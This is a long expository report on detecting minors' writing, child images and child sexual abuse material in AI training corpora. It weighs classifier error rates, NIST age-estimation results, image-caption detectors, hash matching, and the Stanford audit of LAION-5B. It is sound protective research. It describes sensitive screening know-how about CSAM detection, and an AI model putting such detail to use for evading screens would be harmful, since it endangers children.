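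Some corpora lack fan fiction for reasons unrelated to age. *The Pile* (2021), an open training corpus, excludes it because other text was easier to obtain. Archive of Our Own, a fan-fiction site with more than 15 million works, blocked Common Crawl in December 2022, according to *FicSim* (2025). A corpus that draws on earlier Common Crawl snapshots may still contain stories from the site.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that Common Crawl also omits pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. This removes many of the places where teenagers write most. But blogspot.com and fandom.com were among the most frequent domains in the crawl as of December 2025, and minors and adults can both have pages on sites like these. A list of domains cannot separate their pages, so it misses minors' writing on any general-purpose site that the developer is unwilling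 to exclude entirely.

### Searching for stated ages

A pattern search can find "I'm 15" on any site, but most sentences that seem to give the writer's age do not. In *ReportAGE*, Klein, Magge and Gonzalez-Hernandez (2021) wrote 26 search patterns to find tweets that might mention the user's age. Five annotators labelled 11,000 of the matching tweets, and a reader could work out the user's exact age at the time of posting from only 32% of them. Many of the others mentioned a past or future age, or somebody else's birthday.

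Klein and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to identify the genuine statements, and wrote 87 rules to calculate the age from them. If a user writes that her 21st birthday is two years away, for example, the rules subtract two from 21. The complete system had a precision of 80.5% and a detection rate of 91.4%. In 73 tweets it recognised a genuine statement but calculated the wrong age. In 61 of these the age was off by one year, usually too low, so an 18-year-old could be classified as a minor.

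The 91.4% covers only tweets that matched a pattern and gave an age, so it excludes everyone who never mentions one. About one tweet in a thousand matched a pattern, so at the 32% rate, roughly one in 3,000 revealed its writer's age. The system still found an age for 54% of the 245,927 users whose full timelines the researchers had, because those timelines averaged nearly 5,000 tweets. In earlier work that the researchers cite, a search of profiles alone found an age for 0.37% of users. A web page is longer than a tweet, but a developer who cannot tell which pages share a writer is closer to having one tweet from each person than a full timeline.

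Explicit statements of age are also rare in chatbot conversations. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found them in no more than about 1.5% of 1.24 million user messages. People state their age more often when asked. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) analysed 4,172 introductions from a Discord channel that invites users to give their age. The channel is on the server of Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, and the introductions suggest that most of the users who posted them are minors. Some called themselves only "minor" or "teen", so a search for numbers would miss them.

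An "about" page can describe the author of other pages on the same site. Lucy and colleagues paired each "about" page with a random page from its site, and trained a model to extract the roles people claimed for themselves. The model tagged the word "student" about 93,000 times on the sites of 2.6 million individuals. The researchers did not extract ages, and the students include people at university. An age taken from an "about" page might also be wrong for some of the site's posts, which may be years older than that page. Lucy and colleagues also warn of reporting bias, since anyone who leaves out a detail is missing from any analysis of it.

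### Classifying every document

A classifier does not need a list of sites or a stated age, and running one over a large corpus is feasible. *Organize the Web* (2025) labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) by topic and format. Having a language model judge every page takes far more computing than adding up word weights, but the number of false positives is a greater problem than the computing required.

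Suppose minors wrote 2% of a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, or 20 million. A classifier with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would flag 16 million of these and miss 4 million. It would also flag 98 million of the other 980 million documents. Its precision would be 16 million divided by 114 million, or 14%, so about six out of seven flagged documents would not be by minors.

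If the developer deletes everything flagged, the corpus shrinks by 11.4%, and the share written by minors falls from 2% to about 0.45%. If reviewers instead spend ten seconds on each flagged document, they need about 317,000 hours, or roughly 160 years of full-time work for one person.

Changing only the prevalence gives very different results:

| Share written by minors | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
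|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8 million | 99.9 million | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 4 million | 99.5 million | 3.9% |
| 2% | 16 million | 98 million | 14.0% |
| 10% | 80 million | 90 million | 47.1% |
| 50% | 400 million | 50 million | 88.9% |

The 50% row resembles a balanced benchmark, and its precision of almost 89% would make this classifier seem good. Caswell and colleagues give a more extreme example from language identification. Suppose the web had 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 were in a particular language. A classifier that found 99% of those pages and wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the others would produce a collection with less than 0.1% of its pages in that language.

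At a prevalence of 2% and the same detection rate, 50% precision would require a false positive rate of about 1.6%, and 90% precision would require about 0.18%. If the Reddit screen by Namvarpour and colleagues had the same error rates on this corpus as in its evaluation, about half of its flags would be correct. Those rates may well not hold, because stated ages are probably rarer on ordinary web pages than in posts by teenagers discussing their own lives.

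A developer who only wants to estimate prevalence can correct the flagged share for known error rates, but when minors' writing is rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. As prevalence rises from 0.1% to 2%, the number of flags grows only from 100.7 million to 114 million. If the classifier flags 11.4% of the corpus, as in the 2% example, a developer who assumes a false positive rate of 9% instead of the actual 10% would estimate a prevalence of 3.4%, and one who assumes 11% would estimate 0.6%.

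Raising the threshold so that the classifier flags only its most confident cases may not make its flags more accurate on web text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes the closest existing parallel, a search of training corpora for African American Language, the varieties of English associated with Black Americans. The researchers used a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is in African American Language. In C4, a filtered corpus made from Common Crawl, it gave about 60,000 documents a probability of at least 50%. Human annotators judged samples from several probability ranges. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of texts in the lowest range, 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those at 90% or above.

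One possible reason is that documents with extreme scores tend to be unusual. Caswell and colleagues found that repeating a few letters many times, which is rare in clean training data but common on the internet, can raise the score for the wrong language. An age screen might give its highest scores to lists of school vocabulary or pages from shops selling school uniforms. A developer can discover this only by checking flagged pages at each level of confidence, ideally pages by writers of known age.

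Lee points out that formal style and older authorship often go together in ordinary text, so a classifier trained on such text will tend to miss minors who write formally.

The three procedures fail in different places:

| Procedure | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Minors' writing on unlisted and general-purpose sites | Adults' writing on excluded sites; keeping the list current |
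| Stated ages | Nearly everyone who does not mention their age on the page | Labelled examples to separate real statements from false matches |
| Classifying every document | Minors whose writing resembles adults' | Processing the whole corpus; very large numbers of false flags |

Combining a source list with a classifier can improve precision. If a developer first used the list to select sites where minors wrote 20% of the documents, the classifier in the invented example would have a precision of 67% on those sites. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because adults on a fan-fiction site or a youth forum share many of the younger users' interests and vocabulary. If this overlap doubled the false positive rate to 20%, precision would be 50%. The developer would also still have no information about minors' writing on the rest of the web.

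### How much writing by minors corpora contain

Nobody appears to have directly counted the documents by minors in a web corpus or in a released collection of chatbot conversations, including in audits from 2025 and 2026. The 2% in the example is therefore an assumption, and the real share of a given corpus could fall in any of the first few rows of the table.

The closest study for web text is by Gururangan and colleagues, who examined how a filter treats minors' writing rather than how much of it a corpus contains. They rebuilt the quality filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary Common Crawl pages. It scored the high-school articles lower than professional news. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points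 higher than articles about food, after allowing for length and pronouns. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9.

A filter with these preferences would tend to keep a student's long report on an election and discard a short post about her weekend. The remaining writing by minors would then be the kind that an age classifier is most likely to miss. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas also scored higher, though such characteristics explained only about 14% of the variation between schools.

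Quality filters could raise or lower the overall share of text by minors. Gururangan and colleagues compared school articles with professional news, which is a much higher standard than the average web page. Lucy and colleagues tested ten quality and language filters, expecting organisations' more polished pages to do better than individuals' pages, but found the opposite. For example, the rules from DeepMind's Gopher model removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Neither study compared minors with adults across the web.

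The effect could be large in either direction. In *Data Caricatures*, the share of documents that the classifier labelled as African American Language ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a strictly filtered corpus, to 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. This 200-fold difference is not corrected for the classifier's many errors. An estimate of minors' writing in one corpus may therefore be a poor guide to the amount in another.

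Released chatbot conversations are no easier to audit. *WildChat* (2024) introduced a public collection of more than a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who agreed to share them in exchange for free access. Users did not need accounts, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the demographic make-up of these anonymous users is unclear. *Trust No Bot* (2024) documented deeply personal disclosures in the collection but did not study users' ages.

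Grouping conversations by user would give a classifier more evidence about each person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tried this on a later version with 4.8 million conversations, using coded internet addresses and other details to link conversations that might come from the same user. The researchers removed 3,099 addresses that were probably shared networks, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, and they still advise caution about results for individual users. This step could remove a busy school network, so the cleaned data might contain fewer minors than the original.

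An age audit of web text could use the same sample that Pew Research Center drew to estimate how much of the web AI had written. Pew took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. That sample is large enough to keep sampling error small when measuring how many pages a classifier flags. But the audit could only roughly estimate how many pages were by minors unless the classifier's error rates on web pages were known.

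## Detecting children in images

Programs are much worse than people at recognising children in pictures, partly because web images include children who face away from the camera, stand in the background or are drawn rather than photographed. Hash matching doesn't help with ordinary pictures, because it recognises only copies of images already on a list. A developer who wants to find every child needs a detector that can classify images that aren't on a list.

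### The ICCWD benchmark

Kireev and colleagues released their 10,000 labelled image-caption pairs in June 2025 as a benchmark called the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset (ICCWD). It has 1,675 images with a child, judged by apparent age, and 8,262 without. Drawings and statues of children count under the labelling rules, as do blurred pictures and partly visible bodies if the annotator can still recognise a child.

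The annotators labelled the first 1,000 images separately, discussed their disagreements, and did the rest in the same way. Some disagreements arose only because one annotator had overlooked a child in the background. The reported kappa of about 0.98 seems to describe agreement after these discussions, since 63 remaining disagreements in 10,000 images give almost exactly that value. Two people would presumably agree somewhat less often without discussion.

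These rules make ICCWD harder than earlier test sets, which contain only images with visible faces. Some older age datasets sort people into bands such as 10 to 19 or 15 to 20, so they cannot be used to test whether a detector separates minors from adults.

### Face-based age estimators

Most existing child detectors start from the face. A face detector finds each face in the image, and a neural network trained on faces labelled with ages estimates how old each person is. The developer flags the image if any estimate is below 18.

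The details of the last step matter because estimators report age in different forms. Amazon Rekognition Image, a commercial service, gives a range for each face. If the range is 16 to 24, the lower end is a minor's age, but the midpoint, 20, is an adult's. When Kireev and colleagues tried both rules, flagging by the lower end found 64.1% of the child images and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others, while flagging by the midpoint found 61.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%. FairFace, an open model, sorts faces into age bands, including 10 to 19. Creţu and colleagues had to treat that whole band as children when they tested the model, so an 18-year-old counted as a false positive even when FairFace chose the right band.

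Relying on the youngest face also makes group photos more likely to be wrongly flagged. If an estimator mistakes 2% of adults for minors and its errors are independent, a photo of 20 adults has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of being flagged, because one mistake is enough.

This approach cannot detect children whose faces the program does not find. Amazon's service found no face in 15.5% of ICCWD's child images. Some of the children had their backs to the camera, some faces were very small, and some were drawings. Raising the age threshold does not help with these images, so Kireev and colleagues could not raise the detection rate above 84.5%. At that rate, the detector also flagged 72.1% of the images without children. At a detection rate of 74.9%, it still wrongly flagged about 28% of them.

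### Ages close to 18

ICCWD's labels record only how old people look. The best evidence on estimating actual age comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests age-estimation algorithms that developers submit. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on about 11 million photographs of people whose ages were on record. The photographs come from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices.

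In the August 2025 results, the average errors of 33 algorithms for 18- to 24-year-olds in immigration-office photos ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. Even an error of 2.2 years is enough to make an algorithm estimate a 17-year-old's age as 19. Young children's ages are much easier to estimate. The most accurate algorithm was off by an average of about four months for babies under one, compared with 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

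NIST also simulates a rule, used by some shops that sell alcohol, that anyone who looks younger than 25 must prove their age. A "false positive" in this test is a minor whom the algorithm judges to be 25 or older, which would be a miss for someone searching a corpus for children. An algorithm from Regula misjudged 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 2.4% of 17-year-olds in this way. The weakest algorithm, from Hangzhuo AIlu, misjudged 24.6% of 14-year-olds and 52.2% of 17-year-olds.

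The rates also differ by sex and region of birth. Thirty of the 33 algorithms misclassified girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older more often than boys in that age range. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds misclassified as 25 or older, for four algorithms and three of the six regions NIST reports.

| Developer of algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
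|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Czech Technical University (third version) | 15% | 2.2% | 2% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Yoti (third version) | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Neurotechnology (first version) | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

A corpus filter built on the Czech algorithm would therefore tend to miss more pictures of older girls from East Africa than of boys the same age from Eastern Europe. With the usual threshold of 18, it would miss more children in every group, because it would also leave in all the minors whose ages it estimated at 18 to 24. A developer could instead flag everyone who looks under 25, but this would also remove many pictures of adults. Regula's algorithm estimated 12.6% of adults to be under 25, with every age from 18 to 71 weighted equally, and many of them were in fact under 25.

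Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, so these results don't measure the effect of skin tone. They do not try to estimate skin tone from the photographs, which they consider technically problematic. They add that an algorithm may respond to many other features that vary between populations, such as the shape of the jaw or cheekbones. The gap between East African and Eastern European girls could come from any of these.

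Newer algorithms have narrowed some of the gaps. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported that the lowest average error for South Asian women had fallen to 2.5 years in February 2026. Its *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that a Dermalog algorithm had the lowest false positive rate under the 25 rule, at 1.7%, in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, and that differences between demographic groups are shrinking among the latest submissions.

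Official photographs are much better suited to the algorithms than most web images. The people in them mostly face the camera, and in the visa photos the pupils are 69 pixels apart on average, according to NIST. A child in the background of a holiday snapshot may have a face only a few pixels wide. Even among official photographs, the algorithms did worse on NIST's border photos, which officers take with a webcam, than on office photos of similar people.

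Age estimates can vary considerably between similar pictures of the same adult. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took daily over several periods between 2001 and 2023. His estimated age varied from day to day, with a standard deviation of about two years for the most consistent algorithms. In a one-minute phone video of another man, the estimates changed as he talked, smiled, frowned and took off his glasses. An algorithm could easily place two photos of the same 17-year-old on opposite sides of an age threshold.

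The Czech algorithm in the table performs worse on web images. Creţu and colleagues tested it on LAION-Face, a collection of web images in which a program had already detected a human face. They labelled 2,000 of these images themselves, and agreed that 237 showed a child and 1,748 did not. The algorithm wrongly flagged only 1.9% of the images without children, but it found just 75.9% of those with children, even though every image had a detected face.

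### Bodies and whole scenes

Some estimators also use the body. MiVOLO, for example, detects both people and faces and estimates an age from each, so it can in principle recognise a toddler from behind. On LAION-Face, it found 59.1% of the child images whether or not it used body information. This is little evidence about whether body information helps, because every image in LAION-Face is supposed to contain a face. The harder pictures in ICCWD would be a fairer test.

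A visual question answering model takes a picture and a written question, such as whether the picture contains a child, and generates an answer. An image encoder converts the picture into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), which a language model processes with the question. The model does not need to find a face or estimate an age. Because it processes the whole scene, it can use clues such as a school uniform, a playground or a person's height next to an adult. These clues can also mislead it. Caetano and colleagues' model, for example, classified a picture of a woman holding two dolls as containing a child.

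Creţu and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B, an open model of this kind with about seven billion parameters. On ICCWD it found 87.9% of the child images from the picture alone, compared with 61.0% for Amazon's service, but its false positive rate was also higher, at 10.9% against 2.5%. On LAION-Face, Amazon's service found more of the child images, 86.1% against LLaVA's 80.2%. This fits how the two methods work, since Amazon's service is weakest on pictures without a face, and every picture in LAION-Face has one.

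LLaVA answers yes or no, so a developer cannot simply move an age threshold to trade misses against false positives. The developer can mainly change the question or the model, and the effects are hard to predict. When Creţu and colleagues added a definition of a child to the question, the detection rate on ICCWD fell to 84.2% and the false positive rate to 7.7%. Replacing LLaVA's language model with Vicuna improved both rates compared with the original setup, to 90.0% and 8.0%. A version with almost twice as many parameters did no better. LLaVA is small and old by the standards of late 2026, so a developer with a current model might well beat these results.

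LLaVA may also have had an unfair advantage, because its developers had trained it on 595,000 images from CC3M, the source of ICCWD, and 1,983 of these were in the benchmark. That training did not involve child detection, and when Creţu and colleagues left out the 1,983 shared images, the detection rates changed by no more than two or three percentage points.

### Captions

A caption can reveal a child whom the image detector missed. The simplest caption detector looks for words on a list. Creţu and colleagues compiled three such lists from dictionaries and other sources. The shortest contains only "child" and "children", and the next has 211 entries. The longest has 556 entries and adds stated ages, common misspellings, and words that often refer to children but have other meanings too.

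The shortest list found only 10.6% of the child images in ICCWD, because few people write "child" in the caption of a child's picture. The middle list found 39.5% and the longest 46.0%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.6% and then 6.7%. These figures are for whole-word matches. Searching for the entries inside longer words as well catches more spellings, but it also matches unrelated words such as "celebration", which contains "brat". On LAION-Face, searching inside words raised the longest list's detection rate from 32.5% to 37.6% and its false positive rate from 4.2% to 14.8%.

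A language model can use the meaning of the whole caption. Kireev and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, to classify ICCWD's captions, and it found 45.9% of the child images with a false positive rate of 3.3%. Some of its misses were surprising, such as a caption about high school students standing by a locker. Others were unavoidable, such as an image that includes a child but whose caption mentions only a dead whale on a beach. The false alarms included a caption about a pregnant woman's "baby bump" and one about a loft "with twins", probably meaning beds.

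Kireev and colleagues had asked a model whether the caption referred to a child. Creţu and colleagues asked the same model whether the captioned image was likely to contain a child, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. On the same captions, the detection rate rose to 58.8% and the false positive rate rose to 5.9%.

CC3M's captions are unusually tidy because Google removed poorly matched text and replaced names with general words such as "actor". Kireev and colleagues expected caption detectors to do worse on messier data. The word lists did worse on LAION-Face, but DeepSeek's detection rate was higher there, at 67.5%. DeepSeek may have done better because LAION-Face's original captions keep names, dates and other details that a language model can use but a word list cannot. The two datasets also contain different kinds of pictures, which may explain part of the difference.

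### Flagging when either part does

Since image and caption detectors miss different children, both groups of researchers combined them and flagged an image if either part did. If the parts have detection rates *d*₁ and *d*₂ and both find a share *b* of the child images, the combined rate is:

*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ − *b*

The same formula gives the combined false positive rate. In the experiment by Kireev and colleagues, Amazon's service found 64.1% of the child images and DeepSeek found 45.9%, with 34.7% found by both. Together they found 75.3%, the best result in that study. If the two detectors' misses had been unrelated, they would have found about 81% together. Some children are evidently hard for both to detect, for example those whose faces are hidden and whose captions don't mention them.

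The false positives hardly overlapped. Amazon's false positive rate of 5.1% and DeepSeek's 3.3% add up to 8.4%, and the combined rate was 8.2%. Adding a second detector in this way adds nearly all of its false positives, but the only additional children it finds are those the first detector missed.

Creţu and colleagues extended this work in December 2025 by testing more than 20 methods on the two datasets. The table shows some of them. In the rows that mention a caption, LLaVA received both the caption and the image.

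| Method | ICCWD: detection rate | ICCWD: false positive rate | LAION-Face: detection rate | LAION-Face: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest word list, whole words | 46.0% | 6.7% | 32.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on captions | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Amazon, midpoint of age range | 61.0% | 2.5% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA, image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA, image and caption | 89.8% | 13.0% | 85.7% | 3.9% |
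| LLaVA, image and caption, or DeepSeek | 91.7% | 17.5% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| LLaVA, image and caption, or longest word list inside words | 93.9% | 35.0% | 87.3% | 18.1% |

The last row has the highest detection rate for ICCWD in the main comparison. On LAION-Face, the highest rate was 92.4%, from a combination of Amazon and DeepSeek that wrongly flagged 13.3% of the other images. That sample had only 237 child images, so the margin of error on 92.4% is more than three percentage points, and small differences between the best methods on LAION-Face mean little.

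Adding the word list to LLaVA detected a few more child images but caused many more false alarms. On ICCWD, it found about 69 more child images and wrongly flagged about 1,800 more images without children, or 26 false alarms for each additional child image. On LAION-Face, it found four more child images and added about 248 false alarms. Matching whole words would have avoided many of these false alarms. With the Vicuna version of LLaVA, whole-word matching cut the false positive rate on ICCWD from 32.4% to 15.6%, while the detection rate fell only from 94.0% to 92.1%.

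Creţu and colleagues nonetheless used the method in the last row to filter both datasets, because they wanted to test the strictest removal their resources allowed. A developer who also wanted to keep useful training data might well choose another method.

### Time and money

The methods differ greatly in speed. A word list takes less than a thousandth of a second per caption. LLaVA took about 0.17 seconds per image on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, and Amazon and DeepSeek combined took 7.5 seconds. Creţu and colleagues calculate that labelling the roughly two billion images in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, one after another would take between 10 and 476 years at the two slower speeds.

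The lower figure is more manageable than it sounds because LLaVA can run on many processors at once. A thousand A100s would need about four days. Creţu and colleagues used eight A100s to filter LAION-Face's 34.3 million images in nine days. Commercial services are harder to speed up because the provider may limit the number of requests.

For that reason, and because of the price, they did not use Amazon and DeepSeek on LAION-Face, although that combination had the best detection rate. They put the price at $23,400, which presumably includes volume discounts, since their rate of about a tenth of a cent per image would give nearly $36,000. They also estimated a running time of 11,920 days, but 7.5 seconds per image comes to about 2,980 days, a quarter of that. Either running time would make the method impractical for most projects unless the services accepted many requests at once.

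Caetano and colleagues also measured energy use, which was 11.7 kilowatt-hours per 100,000 images for their preferred version of LLaVA and 0.66 for a small face-based age estimator. Two billion images would require about 233 and 13 megawatt-hours, respectively. They judged the smaller model too unreliable for their purpose. It found 85.8% of the child images, but its balanced accuracy of 0.773 implies that it wrongly flagged about 31% of the other images.

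### Children left in and other pictures taken out

About 7% of the 2,267,817 CC3M images available for download, or roughly 160,600, show a child. Missing 6.1% of these leaves about 9,800 undetected, which Creţu and colleagues give as a minimum.

The filter removed about 617,000 images, but only about 151,000 of them, just under a quarter, showed children. It reduced the share of child images in the dataset from about 7% to 0.6%.

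Creţu and colleagues estimate that 518,776 child images remained in LAION-Face after filtering, assuming their filter's 87.3% detection rate. Combining Amazon and DeepSeek, which had a 92.4% detection rate, would have left about 311,000. Both estimates rest on very few observations. The chosen filter missed 30 child images in the labelled sample, each representing about 17,300 in the full dataset. Sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 350,000 to 740,000 for the number that filter left.

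The filter removed 26.7% of the images in LAION-Face, about 9.2 million, of which roughly 39% showed children. Child images fell from 11.9% of the dataset to about 2%. The sample results implied a removal rate of 26.3%, close to the actual figure, which suggests that the filter's error rates on the sample carried over reasonably well to the whole dataset.

A filter with ICCWD's best detection rate would miss about 8.5 million images of children in a dataset of two billion images, 7% of which show children. Whether that is few enough depends on what a model can learn from them. The models that Creţu and colleagues trained on their filtered datasets could still generate children.

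### A detection rate of 99%

Caetano and colleagues reported in April 2025 that a version of LLaVA found 99.0% of child images, much higher than the figures for ICCWD, but on a considerably easier test. They used #PraCegoVer, a collection of Brazilian Instagram posts with captions and descriptions written for people with impaired vision. They searched the text for keywords on topics such as childhood, family, school and the beach, sampled 4,500 posts, and picked out 701 images of identifiable children by hand. They added 663 images without children, some chosen to confuse the models.

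This selection leaves out many of the children who are hardest to find. When a child is in the background of a picture about something else, the caption is unlikely to contain a suitable keyword. The selection also excludes fictional children and children whose faces are not visible. ICCWD includes all of these. Captions and descriptions helped Caetano and colleagues label teenagers correctly, for example when a post from a school showed pupils in uniform, but their detector took only the images as input.

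The version of LLaVA that found 99.0% of the child images also wrongly flagged 24.4% of the other images. Another version found 95.4% and wrongly flagged only 13.3%, but Caetano and colleagues considered it more important to find as many children as possible.

Their results also show that written instructions can have unpredictable effects. The strictest version of the question told the models to disregard cartoons and hidden faces. Even so, the version of LLaVA with the 99.0% result flagged more images, both with and without children, than it did when the question simply asked about children. With the simple question, a version built on the language model Mistral found up to 87.0% of the child images and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the others. With the strictest one, it found 14.7% and wrongly flagged 62.1%. A developer has to test the exact combination of model and wording before relying on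 it.

Caetano and colleagues then ran the best detector on all 272,245 images that remained in #PraCegoVer after cleaning, and it flagged 41,900 (15.4%). In the test, the detector had flagged 24.4% of images without children and nearly all images with them. At those rates it would flag at least 24.4% of any collection, so its false positive rate must have been lower on this one, probably because most Instagram posts are less confusing than the ones picked for the test. The detection rate may have been lower too, but it can't be measured because nobody labelled the full collection.

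The same detector did much worse in a larger test. Caetano and colleagues tested it on 100,000 photographs from Open Images, a Google dataset in which annotators had marked people as "boy", "girl", "man" or "woman". Half the photographs included a boy or girl, and half had only men or women. The detector found 71.7% of the child images and wrongly flagged 16.2% of the others.

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Caetano and colleagues checked the images and found children marked as men or women, children without any label, and many adult women marked as girls. In these cases, a correct answer from the detector counted as an error, so its true detection rate is probably higher than 71.7%, by an unknown amount. The detector also made real mistakes. In particular, it often flagged crowds with no children in them and mistook teenagers for adults.

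## Screening for child sexual abuse imagery

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is generally illegal to possess, so researchers cannot collect and label their own test images of it, as Kireev and colleagues did for ordinary child detectors with ICCWD. A developer who wants to remove CSAM from a corpus has to rely on lists and tools from the few organisations that may handle it. These include the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF).

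The law also makes it hard to check results. Most American institutions cannot legally view the material even to verify a suspected match, according to a 404 Media report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Without a labelled collection, a developer cannot measure a tool's detection rate, and can measure its precision only if someone with legal authority reviews what the tool flagged. Most public figures on CSAM in training data are therefore counts of matches, some confirmed and some not.

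### Matching known images

The standard method is hash matching. An organisation such as NCMEC computes a short code, called a hash, from each image its staff have confirmed as CSAM, and shares only the hashes. The developer hashes the images in the corpus and compares the two lists, so nobody has to send the developer an illegal picture.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on the exact contents of the file. Identical files have identical hashes, but resizing a picture or saving it again gives it a completely different hash. Different files practically never match by accident, but the method's main weakness is that it misses altered copies.

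A perceptual hash is a code based on what a picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the picture to a small grey grid and records, as a 1 or a 0, whether each square is lighter than the next. Resizing the original changes few of these digits. A program reports a match if two codes differ in no more than *t* positions, a threshold the developer chooses. Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, call Microsoft's PhotoDNA the industry standard for this kind of matching.

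A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches, and their number can rise very quickly. Suppose a program compares *N* images with a list of *M* codes, each 64 digits long. If the codes of unrelated images were random, the expected number of false matches would be:

*N* × *M* × [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)] / 2⁶⁴

Here C(64, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* digits differ. With a billion images and ten million listed codes, the expected number of false matches is 0.0005 at a threshold of zero, about 4,500 at five, and about 2.8 million at eight. The example does not describe any actual product, because systems such as PhotoDNA use longer codes and the codes of real pictures are not random. But it shows that raising the threshold slightly can give a developer with a large corpus too many false matches to handle.

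Neither kind of hash can find an image that is not on the list. The UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes this limit in scans of travellers' phones at the border. The scan compares files with a police database of millions of known images, and it will not detect newly made material that the police have not yet added. Scans of a training corpus have the same limit, so a clean result means only that the corpus contained no match to that list on that date.

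### Classifiers and nearest-neighbour search

A classifier can flag images that are not on any list of known abuse images. Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, makes one that estimates the probability that a picture is child sexual abuse material. Such a classifier must determine whether the picture is sexual and whether the person in it is a minor, and its estimate of age is unreliable for people close to 18. Even analysts at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection cannot always tell from an image whether the person is a minor.

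A bigger obstacle to running a classifier over a whole corpus is the rarity of the material. If 3,000 of LAION-5B's 5.85 billion images were CSAM, and a classifier found 99% of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others, it would flag 2,970 images correctly and about 585,000 by mistake, a precision of 0.5%. Someone with legal authority would then have to look at nearly 600,000 images. A classifier is more useful on a small set of images that are already suspect for other reasons.

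Nearest-neighbour search can produce such a set. A model like CLIP represents each image as a vector, and images with similar content tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of the similarity between two vectors **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

An auditor can search for the images most similar to those an authorised organisation has confirmed as child sexual abuse imagery, and list them as candidates for further checks. This finds pictures with similar themes, whereas a perceptual hash finds copies of the same picture. If an unrelated image is mistakenly included among the confirmed ones, the search will also return images similar to it. The search also tends to miss material unlike anything the auditor has already found.

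### The audit of LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) looked for CSAM in LAION-5B using a classifier, nearest-neighbour search and both kinds of hash. David Thiel was then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of online technology. He described the work step by step in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

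The audit began with a tip from another researcher, who had seen suspicious words in the descriptions of some entries in a public dataset but could not get anyone to act (Fortune, 2023). The Observatory submitted that researcher's sample to PhotoDNA and got no matches. The tip still led the team to ask how to search the dataset properly, and they started work in about September 2023.

At the PhotoDNA service's default limit of about five requests a second, checking all of LAION-5B would have taken 37 years. The Observatory therefore selected the entries most likely to be CSAM, using the captions and LAION's own scores for how likely each image was to be sexually explicit. It sent PhotoDNA the web address of each selected image. The service fetched the image and reported whether it matched a known one, so the Observatory did not have to download the images for this step.

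The team sent the addresses of matches to C3P, whose analysts could legally view the images. The analysts separated CSAM from false matches and from images where they could not judge the person's age. The team then searched the dataset for the nearest neighbours of the confirmed images, found hundreds of thousands of new candidates, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.

PhotoDNA could have missed some CSAM, so the team ran the images it did not match through Thorn's classifier in a temporary cloud environment and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. Finally, they compared cryptographic hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from NCMEC. This method detects only exact copies, but it still found some known images because the dataset was so large.

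The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that the researchers viewed no abuse content and reported the image URLs to NCMEC and C3P. The known images came from many kinds of sites, including mainstream social networks, so a blocklist of adult sites would not have kept them all out.

The audit found 3,226 suspected items, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The other 2,218 were not necessarily mistakes, because C3P confirmed matches only where it could. About one in 1.8 million entries was suspected, and about one in 5.8 million was validated.

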